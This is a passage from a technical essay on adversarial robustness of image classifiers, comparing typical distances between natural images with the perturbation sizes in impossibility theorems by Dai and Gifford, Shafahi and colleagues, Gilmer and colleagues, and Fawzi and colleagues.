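standard deviation / mean of the squared distance = √(8Σλ²) / 2Σλ = √(2 / participation ratio)

For a participation ratio of 10, this is 45%. For random 32 × 32 colour arrays, where the ratio is 3,072, the formula gives 2.6%, but the true figure is 2.1%. The formula overestimates here because uniformly distributed values don't have the rare large differences found in a bell curve. It overestimates by the same factor for uniformly grey images, which vary in only one direction.

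The relative spread of the distance is roughly half that of its square. If CIFAR-10's mean squared distance is 386.5 and its variation is split equally among ten directions, two photographs would be about 19.2 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3, about 18 times that for random arrays. About 95% of pairs of photographs would be between 11 and 28 apart, and about one pair in five would be farther apart than two random arrays usually are. These estimates come from a simplified model that applies a participation ratio measured within classes to pairs drawn from the whole collection.

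The wide spread also means that estimating the mean distance takes more pairs. With a thousand independent pairs of photographs, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.14. Matching the precision of a thousand pairs of random arrays would take about 320,000 pairs of photographs.

The weakest part of the model is the normal distribution. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, photographed woodland and found that the scenes were far from normally distributed, and that no local linear filter could make them normal. Their data became close to normal only after gain control, which reduces the signal where contrast is high and amplifies it where contrast is low. So contrast varies a good deal from place to place. If it also varies from one photograph to the next, pairs of low-contrast images will be closer together than the model predicts, and pairs of high-contrast images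 farther apart. The 45% may therefore be too low, and we would need to sample images to find out by how much.

Even so, the usual ∞-norm budget of 8/255 allows a comparatively small 2-norm change of 1.74, about 9% of the average distance between photographs. For a pair only 11 apart, near the bottom of the estimated range, the change is 16% of the distance.

### Nearest neighbours and intrinsic dimension

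The participation ratio describes the broad spread of a collection and is a poor guide to its closest pairs. In the model with ten equal directions, two images that agree in all ten are identical, but real photographs also differ in hundreds of weak directions that carry fine detail. In CIFAR-10, 28% of the variance lies outside the 16 strongest directions, and that alone would put an average pair about 10 apart. Two photographs with the same broad arrangement of light and colour can therefore be well separated, unless both have little detail.

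To describe how images are arranged close up, researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension. If points fill a d-dimensional surface evenly, the number within a small distance r of any point grows as r^d. On a sheet, doubling the radius takes in four times as many points, and in 20 dimensions it takes in about a million times as many. Neighbours in high dimensions therefore crowd together near the edge of any ball. A formula that Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, apply to popular image collections turns this crowding into an estimate. For each image they find the 2-norm distances T₁, T₂, …, T_k to its k nearest neighbours, and then compute

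estimated dimension = 1 / (average of log(T_k / T_j) over all images and over j from 1 to k − 1)

With 20 neighbours, the estimated dimension is 26 for CIFAR-10 and 43 for ImageNet. By the formula, a photograph's twentieth-nearest neighbour is then typically about 4% farther away than the nineteen nearer ones in CIFAR-10, and about 2% farther in ImageNet. If the data evenly filled all 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10's pixel space, the gap would be 0.03%.

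Pope and colleagues repeated the calculation with fewer neighbours, and also on pairs of classes after resizing all images to 32 × 32. The ranges below come from varying the number of neighbours.

| Data set | Values per image | Estimated dimension, whole collection | Estimated dimension, pairs of classes at 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9–19 | 9–13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 11–18 |
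| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 15–22 |

At equal size, ImageNet's photographs still come out more varied than CIFAR-10's. The drop from the third column to the fourth is not due only to resolution, since the fourth uses two classes at a time.

All of these estimates are far below N, but the method cannot reliably detect high dimensions. Pope and colleagues tested it on pictures of basenji dogs from a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The pictures cannot have more dimensions than the list has free numbers. With 10,000 pictures and 20 neighbours, the method estimated 11.8 dimensions for 8 free numbers, 19.0 for 16 and 27.9 for 32, but about 32 for both 64 and 128. An estimate in the thirties might therefore mean 35 dimensions or well over a hundred.

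A second test also suggests that the estimates are too low. The team added random noise to CIFAR-10 in 256 directions, which guarantees at least 256 dimensions, but the estimate rose only to between 20 and 28. With noise in 2,560 directions, it was between 136 and 197. The cause is probably a shortage of images. Salvatore and colleagues similarly point out that a related method, which uses only the two nearest neighbours, underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples is exponential in the true dimension.

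Estimates from other methods vary widely. On CIFAR-10, a method designed to correct for uneven density gave 96 dimensions, the two-neighbour method gave 11, and one that measures distances along chains of neighbours gave 7. The two-neighbour method even gave more dimensions for MNIST than for CIFAR-100, which is hard to believe. Salvatore and colleagues, using their own version of it, found 21 for cats and 23 for trucks, about twice what Pope's team found for all of CIFAR-10. The evidence supports the claim that photographs vary strongly in far fewer directions than they have pixels. It does not support a precise number such as 20, or rule out a few hundred weaker directions.

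Nearest neighbours can be far apart even when the intrinsic dimension is low. In d dimensions, the distance to the nearest neighbour scales as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of images. If d is 26, halving that distance takes 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as many images. Nearest-neighbour distances in a real data set therefore depend partly on its size. They are a poor guide to how close the nearest possible photograph is, because shifting the camera slightly would give a new photograph much closer to the original than any other in the collection.

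### Why natural distances grow with resolution

Suppose one photograph shows grass where another shows sky. If that region covers a single pixel at low resolution, it covers 49 pixels at seven times the resolution in each dimension, and the photographs differ by about the same amount at each one. A higher-resolution image samples the same scene at more points, so each difference adds to the distance more times.

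Shrinking two 224 × 224 photographs to 32 × 32 by averaging 7 × 7 blocks divides the distance between them by at least seven. Within each block, the square of the average difference is at most the average of the squared differences, so the squared distance between the originals is at least 49 times the squared distance between the small versions. Two photographs that are 19 apart at 32 × 32 must therefore be at least 133 apart at 224 × 224. They can be at most √N = 388 apart. Both bounds grow in proportion to the side s, so 2-norm distances between natural images grow at the same rate as distances between random arrays.

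Random arrays drawn afresh at 224 × 224 are also seven times as far apart as those at 32 × 32. The distance between photographs, as a fraction of the distance between random arrays, therefore cannot fall as resolution rises. Suppose a set of large photographs, once shrunk to 32 × 32, has the same pixel variances as CIFAR-10, and so is 87% as far apart as random arrays. The originals are then at least 87% as far apart as random arrays of their own size. The same argument works in the p-norm for every finite p ≥ 1. From 32 × 32 to 224 × 224, the distance between photographs grows by a factor of at least 49 in the 1-norm and 3.7 in the 3-norm, and these minimums again equal the growth for random arrays.

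Growth beyond the minimum depends on the fine detail that shrinking removes. Ruderman and Bialek found that their woodland scenes were scale invariant, meaning that their statistics stayed the same at different magnifications. A closer look keeps revealing new contrast, such as the veins in leaves and the cracks in bark. The mean squared error between two photographs should therefore rise slowly with resolution. Its average cannot exceed 1/2, however, because a value between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4.

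Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, argue that natural images fill image space more sparsely as resolution rises, since the number of possible arrays grows faster than the number that look natural. This is compatible with the growth of distances, because their claim is about the share of arrays that look natural. That share can shrink towards zero while natural images stay as far apart, relative to noise, as they were.

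The relative spread of distances between photographs does not follow the random pattern, although the averages do. With Salvatore and colleagues' participation ratio of about 20 for classes of larger photographs, the spread formula gives a standard deviation of about 16% of the mean for the 2-norm distance, compared with 0.15% for random arrays at 224 × 224. As resolution increases, the number of pixels grows much faster than the number of independent ways photographs can vary, so their distances stay far from equal at resolutions where random arrays are almost equidistant.

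The claim that attacks become small by comparison depends mostly on how the average distance between photographs grows. *Fundamental Limits on the Robustness of Image Classifiers* (Dai and Gifford, 2023) proves that a change growing only as √s in the 2-norm is enough to alter the classification of most arrays in a class. Relative to the typical distance between photographs, this change is about 2.6 times smaller at 224 × 224 than at 32 × 32, the same reduction as for random arrays. The second step of the paper's argument therefore still holds for every finite p ≥ 1 when the comparison uses photographs instead of noise.

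## A proof that counts every pixel array equally

Dai and Gifford's argument begins with a theorem about how small a change can move a pixel array out of its class. They posted the paper online in 2021 and presented it under a new title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. The theorem holds for every classifier and gives every array in image space equal weight, so a screen of static counts as much as a photograph of a cat.

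### Which classes the theorem covers

A classifier gives each array exactly one label, which divides image space into classes. Dai and Gifford call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one array and at most half of all arrays. The upper limit excludes any class that fills most of the space, since it would consist largely of static. It also excludes the trivial case of a program that answers "cat" to everything, which is perfectly robust but has only one class, the whole of image space. Because classes don't overlap, at most one can contain more than half of the arrays, so a network that uses all of its 1,000 labels has at least 999 interesting classes.

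An array is robust to changes of a given size if no such change takes it out of its class. This is the prediction-change definition, so it doesn't matter whether the new label is right.

### How a class expands

The proof uses a graph in which a line joins two arrays if they differ in exactly one value, by any amount. The smallest number of steps between two arrays is their 0-norm distance.

Of all 10 × 10 images whose pixels are each black or white, 46% have at most 49 white pixels. If these images form a class, an image is sure to stay in it after any ten pixel changes only if it has at most 39 white pixels, and just 3.8% of the class does. For 100 × 100 images and a limit of 4,999 white pixels, 4.5% of the class is sure to stay in it after any hundred changes. The larger images have a hundred times as many pixels, but ten times as many changes are enough to move nearly any image out of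 the class, because the number of white pixels in a random image of N pixels varies by only about √N around its average, so most images in the class are just below the limit.

A class with a more cunning shape might seem safer. Dai and Gifford rule this out in four steps:

1. Take any interesting class and find its safe core, the arrays that k changed values cannot take out of the class.
2. Add every array within k steps of the core. By the definition of the core, these arrays also belong to the class, so the enlarged core fills at most half of image space.
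3. Apply an isoperimetric inequality for such graphs, which L. H. Harper published in 1999. If the core's share of image space equals the chance of getting at most r heads in N coin tosses, the enlarged core's share is at least the chance of getting at most r + k heads. The coin may be biased, and the inequality uses the bias that gives the slowest growth.
4. Compare the two chances. The number of heads rarely strays more than a few multiples of √N from its average. If "at most r + k heads" has a chance of half or less, "at most r heads" has a much smaller one, and the core is at most 2e^(−2(k−1)²/N) of the class.

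They also show that this ratio only falls as the class shrinks, so a small class is no safer than one that fills half the space. Setting k to 2 + c√N gives the theorem:

share of an interesting class that is robust to 2 + c√N changed values < 2e^(−2c²), for any c above 0

For all but 1% of a class, c is 1.63. In a 224 × 224 colour image, √N is 388, so changing 633 of the 150,528 values is enough. In a 32 × 32 colour image, changing 92 of the 3,072 values is enough. Since √N is s√h, the number of changes grows in proportion to the side of the image, not its area. The proof also works with whole pixels in place of single values, and then changing 366 of the 50,176 pixels in the larger image is enough.

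The theorem guarantees only that such a change exists. It gives no method for finding one, and the attacker cannot choose the new class.

### Other norms and the number of brightness levels

No value can change by more than 1, so a change to k values has a p-norm of at most k^(1/p). For the larger image, the 2-norm is at most √633.5, or about 25.2.

That figure assumes that every change is a full switch between black and white. If an image has many brightness levels, slight adjustments to many values cost less in the 2-norm. Dai and Gifford use this to prove a second bound. They divide the N-dimensional cube into small boxes, one for each array, with sides of 1/2ᵇ for images with b bits per value. An attacker starts at an array and jumps to a random point in its box. From there the attacker moves a distance of at most c to a point in the box of some array of another class, and finally jumps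 to that array. Each jump covers at most √N/2ᵇ. For all but 2e^(−c²/2) of the class, the middle move is possible, and so a 2-norm change of the following size is enough:

c + 2√N/2ᵇ

For all but 1% of a class, c is now 3.26. At 8 bits the total is 6.3 for a 224 × 224 colour image and 3.7 for a 32 × 32 one. For higher norms, the bound is this total raised to the power 2/p.

More brightness levels therefore make classes easier to leave. For the larger image, the better of the two bounds is 25.2 at up to 5 bits per value, 15.4 at 6 bits, 6.3 at 8 bits and 3.4 at 12 bits. With unlimited bits, the bound would be 3.26 at every resolution.

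These constants could be smaller, because Dai and Gifford drop a factor of √(2π), about 2.5, from the isoperimetric inequality for the cube. Keeping that factor reduces 3.26 to 1.30, and the totals for 8-bit images to 4.3 and 1.7.

### A classifier that comes close to the limit

Dai and Gifford built a simple classifier to show that no theorem about all classifiers could have a much better rate. It adds up all N values and answers 0 if the sum is below N/2 and 1 otherwise, which sorts arrays into dark and light. The sum for a random array typically differs from N/2 by an amount proportional to √N, and changing one value moves the sum by at most 1. Most dark arrays therefore need a number of changes proportional to √N to become light.

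Their exact result is that at least a share 1 − 4c of the dark class is robust to c√N − 2 changed values. At 224 × 224, at least 1% of the class is robust to 94 changes, while 633 changes are enough for the other 99%. A variant of their classifier narrows this gap by counting the values above one half and checking whether they are in the minority. In a random array, this count has a standard deviation of √N/2, or 194, so about 1% of the minority class needs more than 500 changes. Therefore, no proof that covers every classifier can lower the 633 much below 500.

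In the 2-norm, Dai and Gifford guarantee only that 1% of the dark class withstands a change of 0.038, far below 6.3. The true figure for their classifier is higher, because brightening an array takes the smallest change when many values each rise by one level, and even then about 1% of the dark class needs a change of more than 1.06. The smallest change that works for 99% of any interesting class of 8-bit images at this resolution is therefore between about 1.1 and 4.3.

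### Comparison with typical distances

For 8-bit colour images, the table compares the size of the changes needed to alter the classification of 99% of the images in an interesting class with the average distance between two random arrays.

| p | Change at 32 × 32 | Share of random-array distance | Change at 224 × 224 | Share of random-array distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 3.0% | 633 | 0.4% |
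| 1 | 92 | 9.0% | 633 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 16% | 6.3 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 35% | 3.4 | 14% |
| ∞ | 1 | 102% | 1 | 100% |

For every finite p, the share falls as images grow. The 2-norm share is 2.4% for a 1,024 × 1,024 image and levels off near 1.9% for larger images, because the two jumps in the proof grow as fast as the distance between random arrays. Beyond about 15,000 pixels per side, the bound from counting changed values becomes smaller, and the share starts falling again, towards zero.

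The 32 × 32 figures are large by the standards of actual attacks. At that size, the usual ∞-norm budget of 8/255 allows a 2-norm change of at most 1.74, less than half of 3.7. At 224 × 224, it allows up to 12.2, about twice the 6.3. Even at the larger size, the theorem doesn't establish that an attack within 8/255 exists, because a 2-norm change of 6.3 may alter some values by much more than 8/255.

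The bound is useless for the ∞-norm itself, because a change of 1 can turn any array into any other. Even a better proof could not give a bound that shrinks as resolution grows. Suppose a classifier answers "dark" whenever the first value of an 8-bit array is below 128, and ignores the rest. At every resolution, 94% of the dark class stays dark after any change of 8/255, and moving 99% of the class takes a change of about half the full brightness range. An attacker who works in the 2-norm, by contrast, can always flip this classifier with a change of about 0.5, by altering that one value.

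The comparison also holds for photographs, because the distances between them grow with resolution at least as fast as the distances between random arrays. The change of 3.7 is about 19% of the typical 2-norm distance between 32 × 32 photographs. For the same photographs at 224 × 224, the change of 6.3 is at most 4.7% of the typical distance.

Using photographs thus changes the constant but not the rate, and "small relative to typical distances" is a fair description for large images. It is less accurate for small ones, because some pairs of 32 × 32 photographs are only about 11 apart, and 3.7 is a third of that.

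### Almost every array, but which ones?

The more serious gap is that "all but 1%" refers to arrays, and almost no arrays are photographs. Ruderman (1994) called the volume of image space that natural images occupy "infinitesimally small". So the theorem would still be true if every photograph fell within the exempt 1%.

Dai and Gifford's own brightness classifier shows how this can happen. The average brightness of a random 224 × 224 colour array is almost always within 0.002 of one half, so nearly every array lies close to the border between dark and light. Photographs vary far more in average brightness. If a photograph's average is 0.4, the sum of its values is 15,053 below the threshold, so an attacker would have to change at least 15,053 values, or make a 2-norm change of about 39, to have it classified as light. The theorem's corresponding figures are 633 values and a 2-norm change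 of 6.3. Sorting pictures into dark and light is not a useful task, but the classifier is robust for most photographs even though small changes can alter its output for almost all arrays.

Recent models of photographs give an idea of how small a share of all pixel arrays photographs make up. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) describes a network trained to estimate how probable any 64 × 64 colour photograph is. Such a model can compress photographs by giving short codes to probable images and long codes to improbable ones. This one would need an average of 3.36 bits per value, and the other methods listed in the paper would need between 2.99 and 3.81. A random 8-bit array needs 8 bits per value.

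A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values. If photographs were 2^(3.36 × 12,288) equally likely arrays, they would make up about one in 10^17,000 of all arrays of that size. The assumption of equal likelihood is crude, because Guth and colleagues found that densely textured photographs are much less probable than sparse ones. They also warn that how researchers prepare the images can shift figures like 3.36 bits per value by half a bit or more. A shift of half a bit would change the exponent of 17,000 by about 1,850, which doesn't affect the argument. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that the share of image space that real image classes occupy shrinks exponentially as resolution, and so the number of values, increases.

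A bigger budget lets an attacker reach more of a class, but it can't make the theorem cover photographs. Take a class that fills half of image space and includes all the photographs. For the exempt share to be smaller than the share of photographs, the attacker would have to change about 15,600 values, more than the image has. As long as photographs need fewer than about 5.1 bits per value, the required number of changes exceeds N, the number of values in the image, at every resolution.

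The theorem does apply to photographs if a class contains little else. If a classifier answered "cat" only for actual cat photographs and "other" for everything else, nearly all of those photographs would be a few changes away from "other". A better classifier avoids this by also answering "cat" for the blurred, noisy and slightly altered arrays around each photograph. These extra arrays vastly outnumber the photographs, so they can fill the region near the class's border while the photographs lie farther inside, where a few changes can't move them out of the class. Whether every photograph has enough room around it depends on how close it is to photographs of other classes, and the theorem gives no information about those distances.

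Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, make a similar objection to impossibility proofs in general. They accept that the safe core of any class has a tiny volume, but point out that natural images may also be concentrated in tiny volumes. They cite human vision as evidence that such proofs can be too general, because it is robust to small 2-norm changes to photographs.

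### The person in the room

Before that objection appeared, Dai and Gifford had drawn the opposite conclusion from human vision. They argue that people are classifiers too, so the theorem must apply to them. They imagine a room with a person, a monitor and a set of labels. The person labels each image that appears on the monitor or leaves it unlabelled. A computer stores each decision and repeats it if the same image returns, so every image has one fixed answer. Anyone could build such a room, so they maintain that it is not a mere abstraction.

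Dai and Gifford then assume that the person leaves at least half of all images unlabelled, which is reasonable if none of the labels fits static. The labelled images together therefore form an interesting class, so changing a few hundred values can turn most of them into images the person would not label. They conclude that the "meaning" in most meaningful images comes from tiny fluctuations.

Their illustration is a line drawing of a parachute, laid over a photograph and over a field of static. In both cases a viewer can see the parachute, although the drawing changes only a small part of the image. The 366 pixels that suffice at 224 × 224 would be enough to draw the outline of a circle, one pixel thick and about half as wide as the picture. The length of a line grows with the side of the image, while the total number of pixels grows with the area, so line drawings match the theorem's rate.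 This holds only if the line stays one pixel wide, which makes it thinner relative to the picture as the image grows. If the line's width grows with the image, the number of altered pixels grows with the area.

The match also fails in the 2-norm. Switching 366 pixels between black and white in all three channels changes the image by 33, about five times the 6.3 that the theorem requires. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that line drawings can be large by this measure, and leave open what kind of small 2-norm change could erase an image's meaning for a person.

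The argument about the room is valid, but "most labelled images" again means most pixel arrays. Adding random noise to every value in a 32 × 32 photograph of a cat gives about 10^890 times as many possible versions when the noise can reach 20 brightness levels as when it can reach 10. The number keeps multiplying as the noise increases, so nearly all of the images that the person labels "cat" are ones in which the cat is barely visible. A small further change can therefore hide it, even if people are very reliable on clear photographs.

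Dai and Gifford also conclude that if people respond to certain small changes, a vision system designed to see as people do should respond to them too, so robustness to every small change would be the wrong goal. The parachute example supports this even without the theorem, because a viewer who sees a parachute in the altered picture is not making a mistake.

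## Proofs that assume how images are spread out

Dai and Gifford's theorem could hold even if every photograph belonged to the exempt 1% of arrays. Four proofs from 2018 avoid this problem by assuming something about where a classifier's inputs lie in image space, then limiting how robust the classifier can be on those inputs rather than on all arrays. The results apply to photographs only to the extent that photographs fit the assumptions.

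### From volume to probability

Shafahi and colleagues (ICLR 2019) describe each class by a probability density on image space, which is high where images of the class are common and zero where there are none. The density's highest value is called the density ceiling, U. If a class is spread evenly over the whole cube, its density is 1 everywhere, so U = 1, the lowest possible value. If it is spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, U = 10.

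The proof has five steps:

1. Take a class, such as "cat", whose label the classifier gives to at most half of image space.
2. The arrays with other labels then fill at least half of the cube.
3. Add every array within a 2-norm distance ε of them. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, this enlarged region leaves out at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the volume.
4. The arrays left out are the safe ones. The classifier labels them "cat", and no change of size ε alters that.
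5. A region of volume V contains at most a share U × V of the class's images, because the density never exceeds U.

The result is a lower limit on the share of the class's images that the classifier either gets wrong already or would get wrong after a change of at most ε:

share misclassified or vulnerable ≥ 1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

The inequality in step 3 comes from a similar one for the bell curve. Suppose we draw N independent numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and replace each number t with Φ(t), the share of the bell curve that lies below t. The new numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, so they form a random array. For points drawn from a bell curve, the region that grows most slowly, among those containing half of the probability, is everything on one side of a flat plane through the centre. Enlarging it by a distance d leaves out 1 − Φ(d) of the probability. Replacing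 the numbers shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5, so enlarging a region of the cube by ε covers at least as much probability as enlarging the matching bell-curve region by √(2π)ε.

### The exponent in the printed theorem

The latest version of the paper has −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct this to −πε². The correction follows in one line from the paper's own lemma, which says that the volume left out is at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε), and the standard estimate 1 − Φ(t) ≤ e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)):

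1 − Φ(√(2π)ε) ≤ e^(−(√(2π)ε)²/2) / (√(2π)ε × √(2π)) = e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

The paper's appendix omits the ½ from the standard estimate, which doubles the exponent. The version that Shafahi and colleagues submitted to ICLR and the project page at the University of Maryland both have the right exponent but leave ε out of the denominator. That formula matches the correct one at ε = 1 and overstates the guarantee for smaller ε.

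The doubled exponent makes the theorem false, as Dai and Gifford's brightness classifier shows. About 1.0 in ten million random 32 × 32 colour arrays are dark and more than 1.5 away from every light array. The printed formula gives an upper bound of 0.77 in ten million, and the corrected formula gives one of about 900 in ten million.

### When a class fills the cube evenly

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the limit is 1 − e^(−π)/(2π), or 0.993, so at least 99.3% of the class's images are misclassified or vulnerable. This holds at any resolution because the formula doesn't include the number of dimensions. A change of 1 is 4.4% of the typical distance between random 32 × 32 colour arrays, and 0.6% of the typical distance between random 224 × 224 ones.

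Much of that 99.3%, however, consists of images that are misclassified without any attack. If a class is spread evenly over the cube and the classifier gives its label to at most half of the cube, at least half of the class's images are already misclassified. Accurate classification is possible only if the classes occupy different regions, which raises U. For ten classes that each fill a tenth of the cube, U = 10, and the guarantee at ε = 1 falls to 93%. For a thousand equal classes, U = 1,000, and the guarantee at ε = 1 disappears, but raising ε to 1.71 restores it to 99%.

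A moderate U therefore hinders the attacker only slightly, because e^(−πε²) falls so quickly as ε grows. The guarantee takes effect roughly when πε² exceeds the natural logarithm of U.

### What the density ceiling does

The more tightly a class's images are packed, the higher their peak density must be and the weaker the guarantee becomes. In thousands of dimensions, even slight packing makes U enormous. The table shows this effect for 32 × 32 colour images, assuming each value in a class's images is spread evenly over only part of the range from 0 to 1.

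| Range of each value | U | 2-norm change needed for a 99% guarantee | Typical distance between two images in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 22.6 |
| 0 to 255/256 | 170,000 | 2.1 | 22.5 |
| 0 to 0.9 | about 10^141 | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| 0 to 0.5 | about 10^925 | 26.0 | 11.3 |

The 8/255 budget allows a change of at most 1.74. For a change of that size, the guarantee is empty even in the second row, where the images avoid only the brightest 1/256 of the range. In the last row, the guarantee requires a change more than twice the distance between two images in the class.

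When the guarantee is empty, a class may be safe or unsafe. In the second row, multiplying every array by 255/256 shrinks the cube onto the class's region and moves no array by more than 0.22. The argument for U = 1 therefore still works if the attacker can change an array by 0.22 more, and a change of 1.74 is enough to get more than 99.9% of the class misclassified. In the last row, the class can be very safe, because under the brightness classifier nearly all of its images would be dark and more than 13 away from any light array.

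Shafahi and colleagues list an exponentially large U as one way to escape their theorem. They also note that U is infinite if images lie on a thin surface with no volume, as many researchers suspect photographs do. They propose adding random noise to every value, which thickens the surface, and then attacking the noisy image. This makes U finite, but it may still be too large for the theorem to be useful. With noise of up to 8/255 in either direction, U for 32 × 32 colour images could be as high as 10^3,694. The theorem would then require a change of about 52, which is close to the cube's longest diagonal of 55.4.

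Because U is the density at a single worst point, a few near-identical images can raise it for a whole class. If 1% of the images cause the peak, applying the theorem to the other 99% avoids the problem, but this doesn't work when nearly all of the images are tightly packed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call a class localised if almost all of it lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as N grows. If that volume is e^(−λN), U is at least about e^(λN), and the guarantee requires a mean squared error of roughly λ/π or more at every resolution. The 8/255 budget has a mean squared error of 0.00098, so λ would have to be below about 0.003 for the guarantee to apply. Their estimates of λ for real image classes are at least 200 times higher.

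A weaker theorem in the same paper by Shafahi and colleagues guarantees only that at least one image in the class is vulnerable. It requires the class to occupy more than ½e^(−πε²) of the cube's volume, or about 10^−137 for ε = 10. Although this fraction is tiny, a class of 224 × 224 colour images is too small if each colour value is confined to 99.7% of its range.

The authors acknowledge that nobody knows the true U of a class of photographs. They expected it to be lower for varied photographs than for simple digits, and used enlarged digits to explore the idea. If they were right, varied classes would be harder to protect.

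### Why the bound is weak in the ∞-norm

A change with a 2-norm of at most ε also has an ∞-norm of at most ε, so the same formula applies to both. But ∞-norm limits are usually far below 1. At 8/255, or 0.031, the formula gives a negative number even for U = 1. Using Φ directly instead of the estimate gives 53%, but 50 percentage points of that are images the classifier misclassifies without an attack.

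A better proof could not raise this figure much. With the classifier that uses only an array's first value, 46.9% of evenly spread images are classified as dark and stay so under any change within this budget, which matches the theoretical maximum to three digits. Shafahi and colleagues also note that some regions of the cube grow almost as slowly in the ∞-norm as their inequality allows.

The guarantee can be stronger for small classes. If a class's images are spread evenly over the region that has its label, and that region is a thousandth of the cube, at least 23% of them are misclassified or vulnerable at 8/255. If they are spread over only half of that region, U doubles and the guarantee is empty again.

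Shafahi and colleagues prove a separate bound for attackers who change a limited number of values. The bound is 1 − 2U × e^(−k²/N), where k is the number of changed values. For a 224 × 224 colour image, which has N = 150,528 values, and with U = 1, the bound reaches 99% when k is 893, compared with 633 in Dai and Gifford's theorem.

### Error rates and distance on spheres

Instead of starting from the size of a class, Gilmer and colleagues start from a classifier's error rate. Their theorem concerns the inner of their two concentric spheres, which has a radius of 1, and the set of points on it that a network gets wrong. Among all sets of a given size, a round cap at one pole has the largest average distance from points on the sphere. In many dimensions, almost all of the sphere lies near the equator, and even a cap that covers just 1% of the surface nearly reaches it. The limit is approximately

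average distance to the nearest error ≤ t/√N

where t is the number that a bell-curve value exceeds with probability equal to the error rate. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% means that the average point is at most about 0.10 from an error. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

The team trained 60 networks of three designs and found that the distances were close to this limit whenever errors were common enough to measure. A network whose formula suited the task, trained on unlimited data, solved it perfectly and had no adversarial examples. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem uses the error-region definition.

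The proof depends on the sphere being equally wide in every direction. Photographs vary far more in some directions than in others, so errors could lie far from most images, at the end of a wide direction. Gilmer and colleagues pointed this out themselves and built an example from MNIST. They took the direction in which the digits vary most and marked off the region containing the 1% of digits at one end. The average digit is 6.59 from that region. An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7%, and its nearest errors were 1.3 away on average. A network trained on attacked images had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but its nearest errors were about 5.0 away. A better attack might find closer ones.

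In the simplified model of CIFAR-10 that splits all variation equally among ten directions, the same construction puts the 1% region about 10 from the average photograph, more than half the typical distance of 19. An error rate of 1% alone therefore doesn't determine whether errors are close to most photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, includes the sphere bound with the caveat that it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples on its own.

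The link between errors and distance does hold for noisy copies of a photograph. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) considers copies made by adding bell-curve noise with the same spread in every direction. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong, at least half of the copies are within a distance of 0.23 of an image it gets wrong. For comparison, the noise moves a 32 × 32 colour image by about 5.5. The result does not apply to the clean photograph.

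### Images from a smooth generator

Even if images fill no volume, so that U is infinite, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues can still apply. They assume that a generator makes every image from a list of d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve. The generator must be smooth, which in the simplest case means that changing the list by a 2-norm distance t changes the image by at most L × t. Each class of images then corresponds to a region in the space of lists, where the bell-curve inequality applies. A short step from one region to another in that space produces a small change in the image. If no class has more than half of the images, the theorem gives

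share of images whose label a change of size η can alter ≥ 1 − √(π/2) × e^(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L, this is 83%. Suppose the images are scaled so that their typical distance from solid black is about √d, the typical length of the list. If L = 1 on that scale, a change of 2L is about 6% of that distance for d = 1,000, 20% for d = 100 and 63% for d = 10. The result depends on how many ways the images can vary, not on how many pixels they have.

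Like the original, the altered image comes from the generator, not from adding static to the original. The paper also proves that if two classifiers rarely disagree, a single small change can usually fool both.

To get numbers for real data sets, the team trained generators with d = 100 and estimated their smoothness. The table gives the size of change that is enough to alter the classification of a quarter of the images, as a share of the typical distance between an image and an all-black one.

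| Data set | Theoretical limit | Measured on ordinary networks | Measured on a network trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 36% | 0.4–1.4% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

A typical CIFAR-10 photograph is at a distance of about 30 from an all-black image, so the theoretical limit is a change of about 3. That is well above the 1.74 that the 8/255 budget allows, and fifty times the change needed to fool the most robust network tested. So the theorem doesn't explain why these networks were so easy to fool.

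The theorem's limit on robustness would be weak if photographs varied in only a few ways, or if wide gaps separated the classes. A smooth generator turns neighbouring lists into similar images, so it can't jump from cats to trucks without producing images in between. An abrupt jump requires a large L, which weakens the limit. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if human vision withstands small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and high-dimensional. They suggested that a separate generator for each class might be more realistic. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proved limits for that case and again found a large gap between the limits and the robustness of the best models.

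The generator doesn't have to be exact. If its images can be turned into real ones by moving them an average distance of δ, the limit on the average change rises by δ. To guarantee an average change of 1.74 or less, δ would have to be under a tenth of the typical distance between CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Any space with concentration of measure

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that such proofs need neither a sphere nor a bell curve. They define α(b) as the largest share of a space that can lie farther than b from a set that fills at least half of it. Concentration of measure means that α(b) falls quickly as b grows. Their proof enlarges a classifier's error region twice:

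1. Choose b₁ so that α(b₁) is below the error rate. Suppose at least half of the space were farther than b₁ from every error. All but a share α(b₁) of the space would lie within b₁ of that half. The errors fill more than this share, so at least one would be within b₁ of the half, which is a contradiction. More than half of the space is therefore within b₁ of an error.
2. Enlarge this region by b₂. At most a share α(b₂) of the space remains outside.

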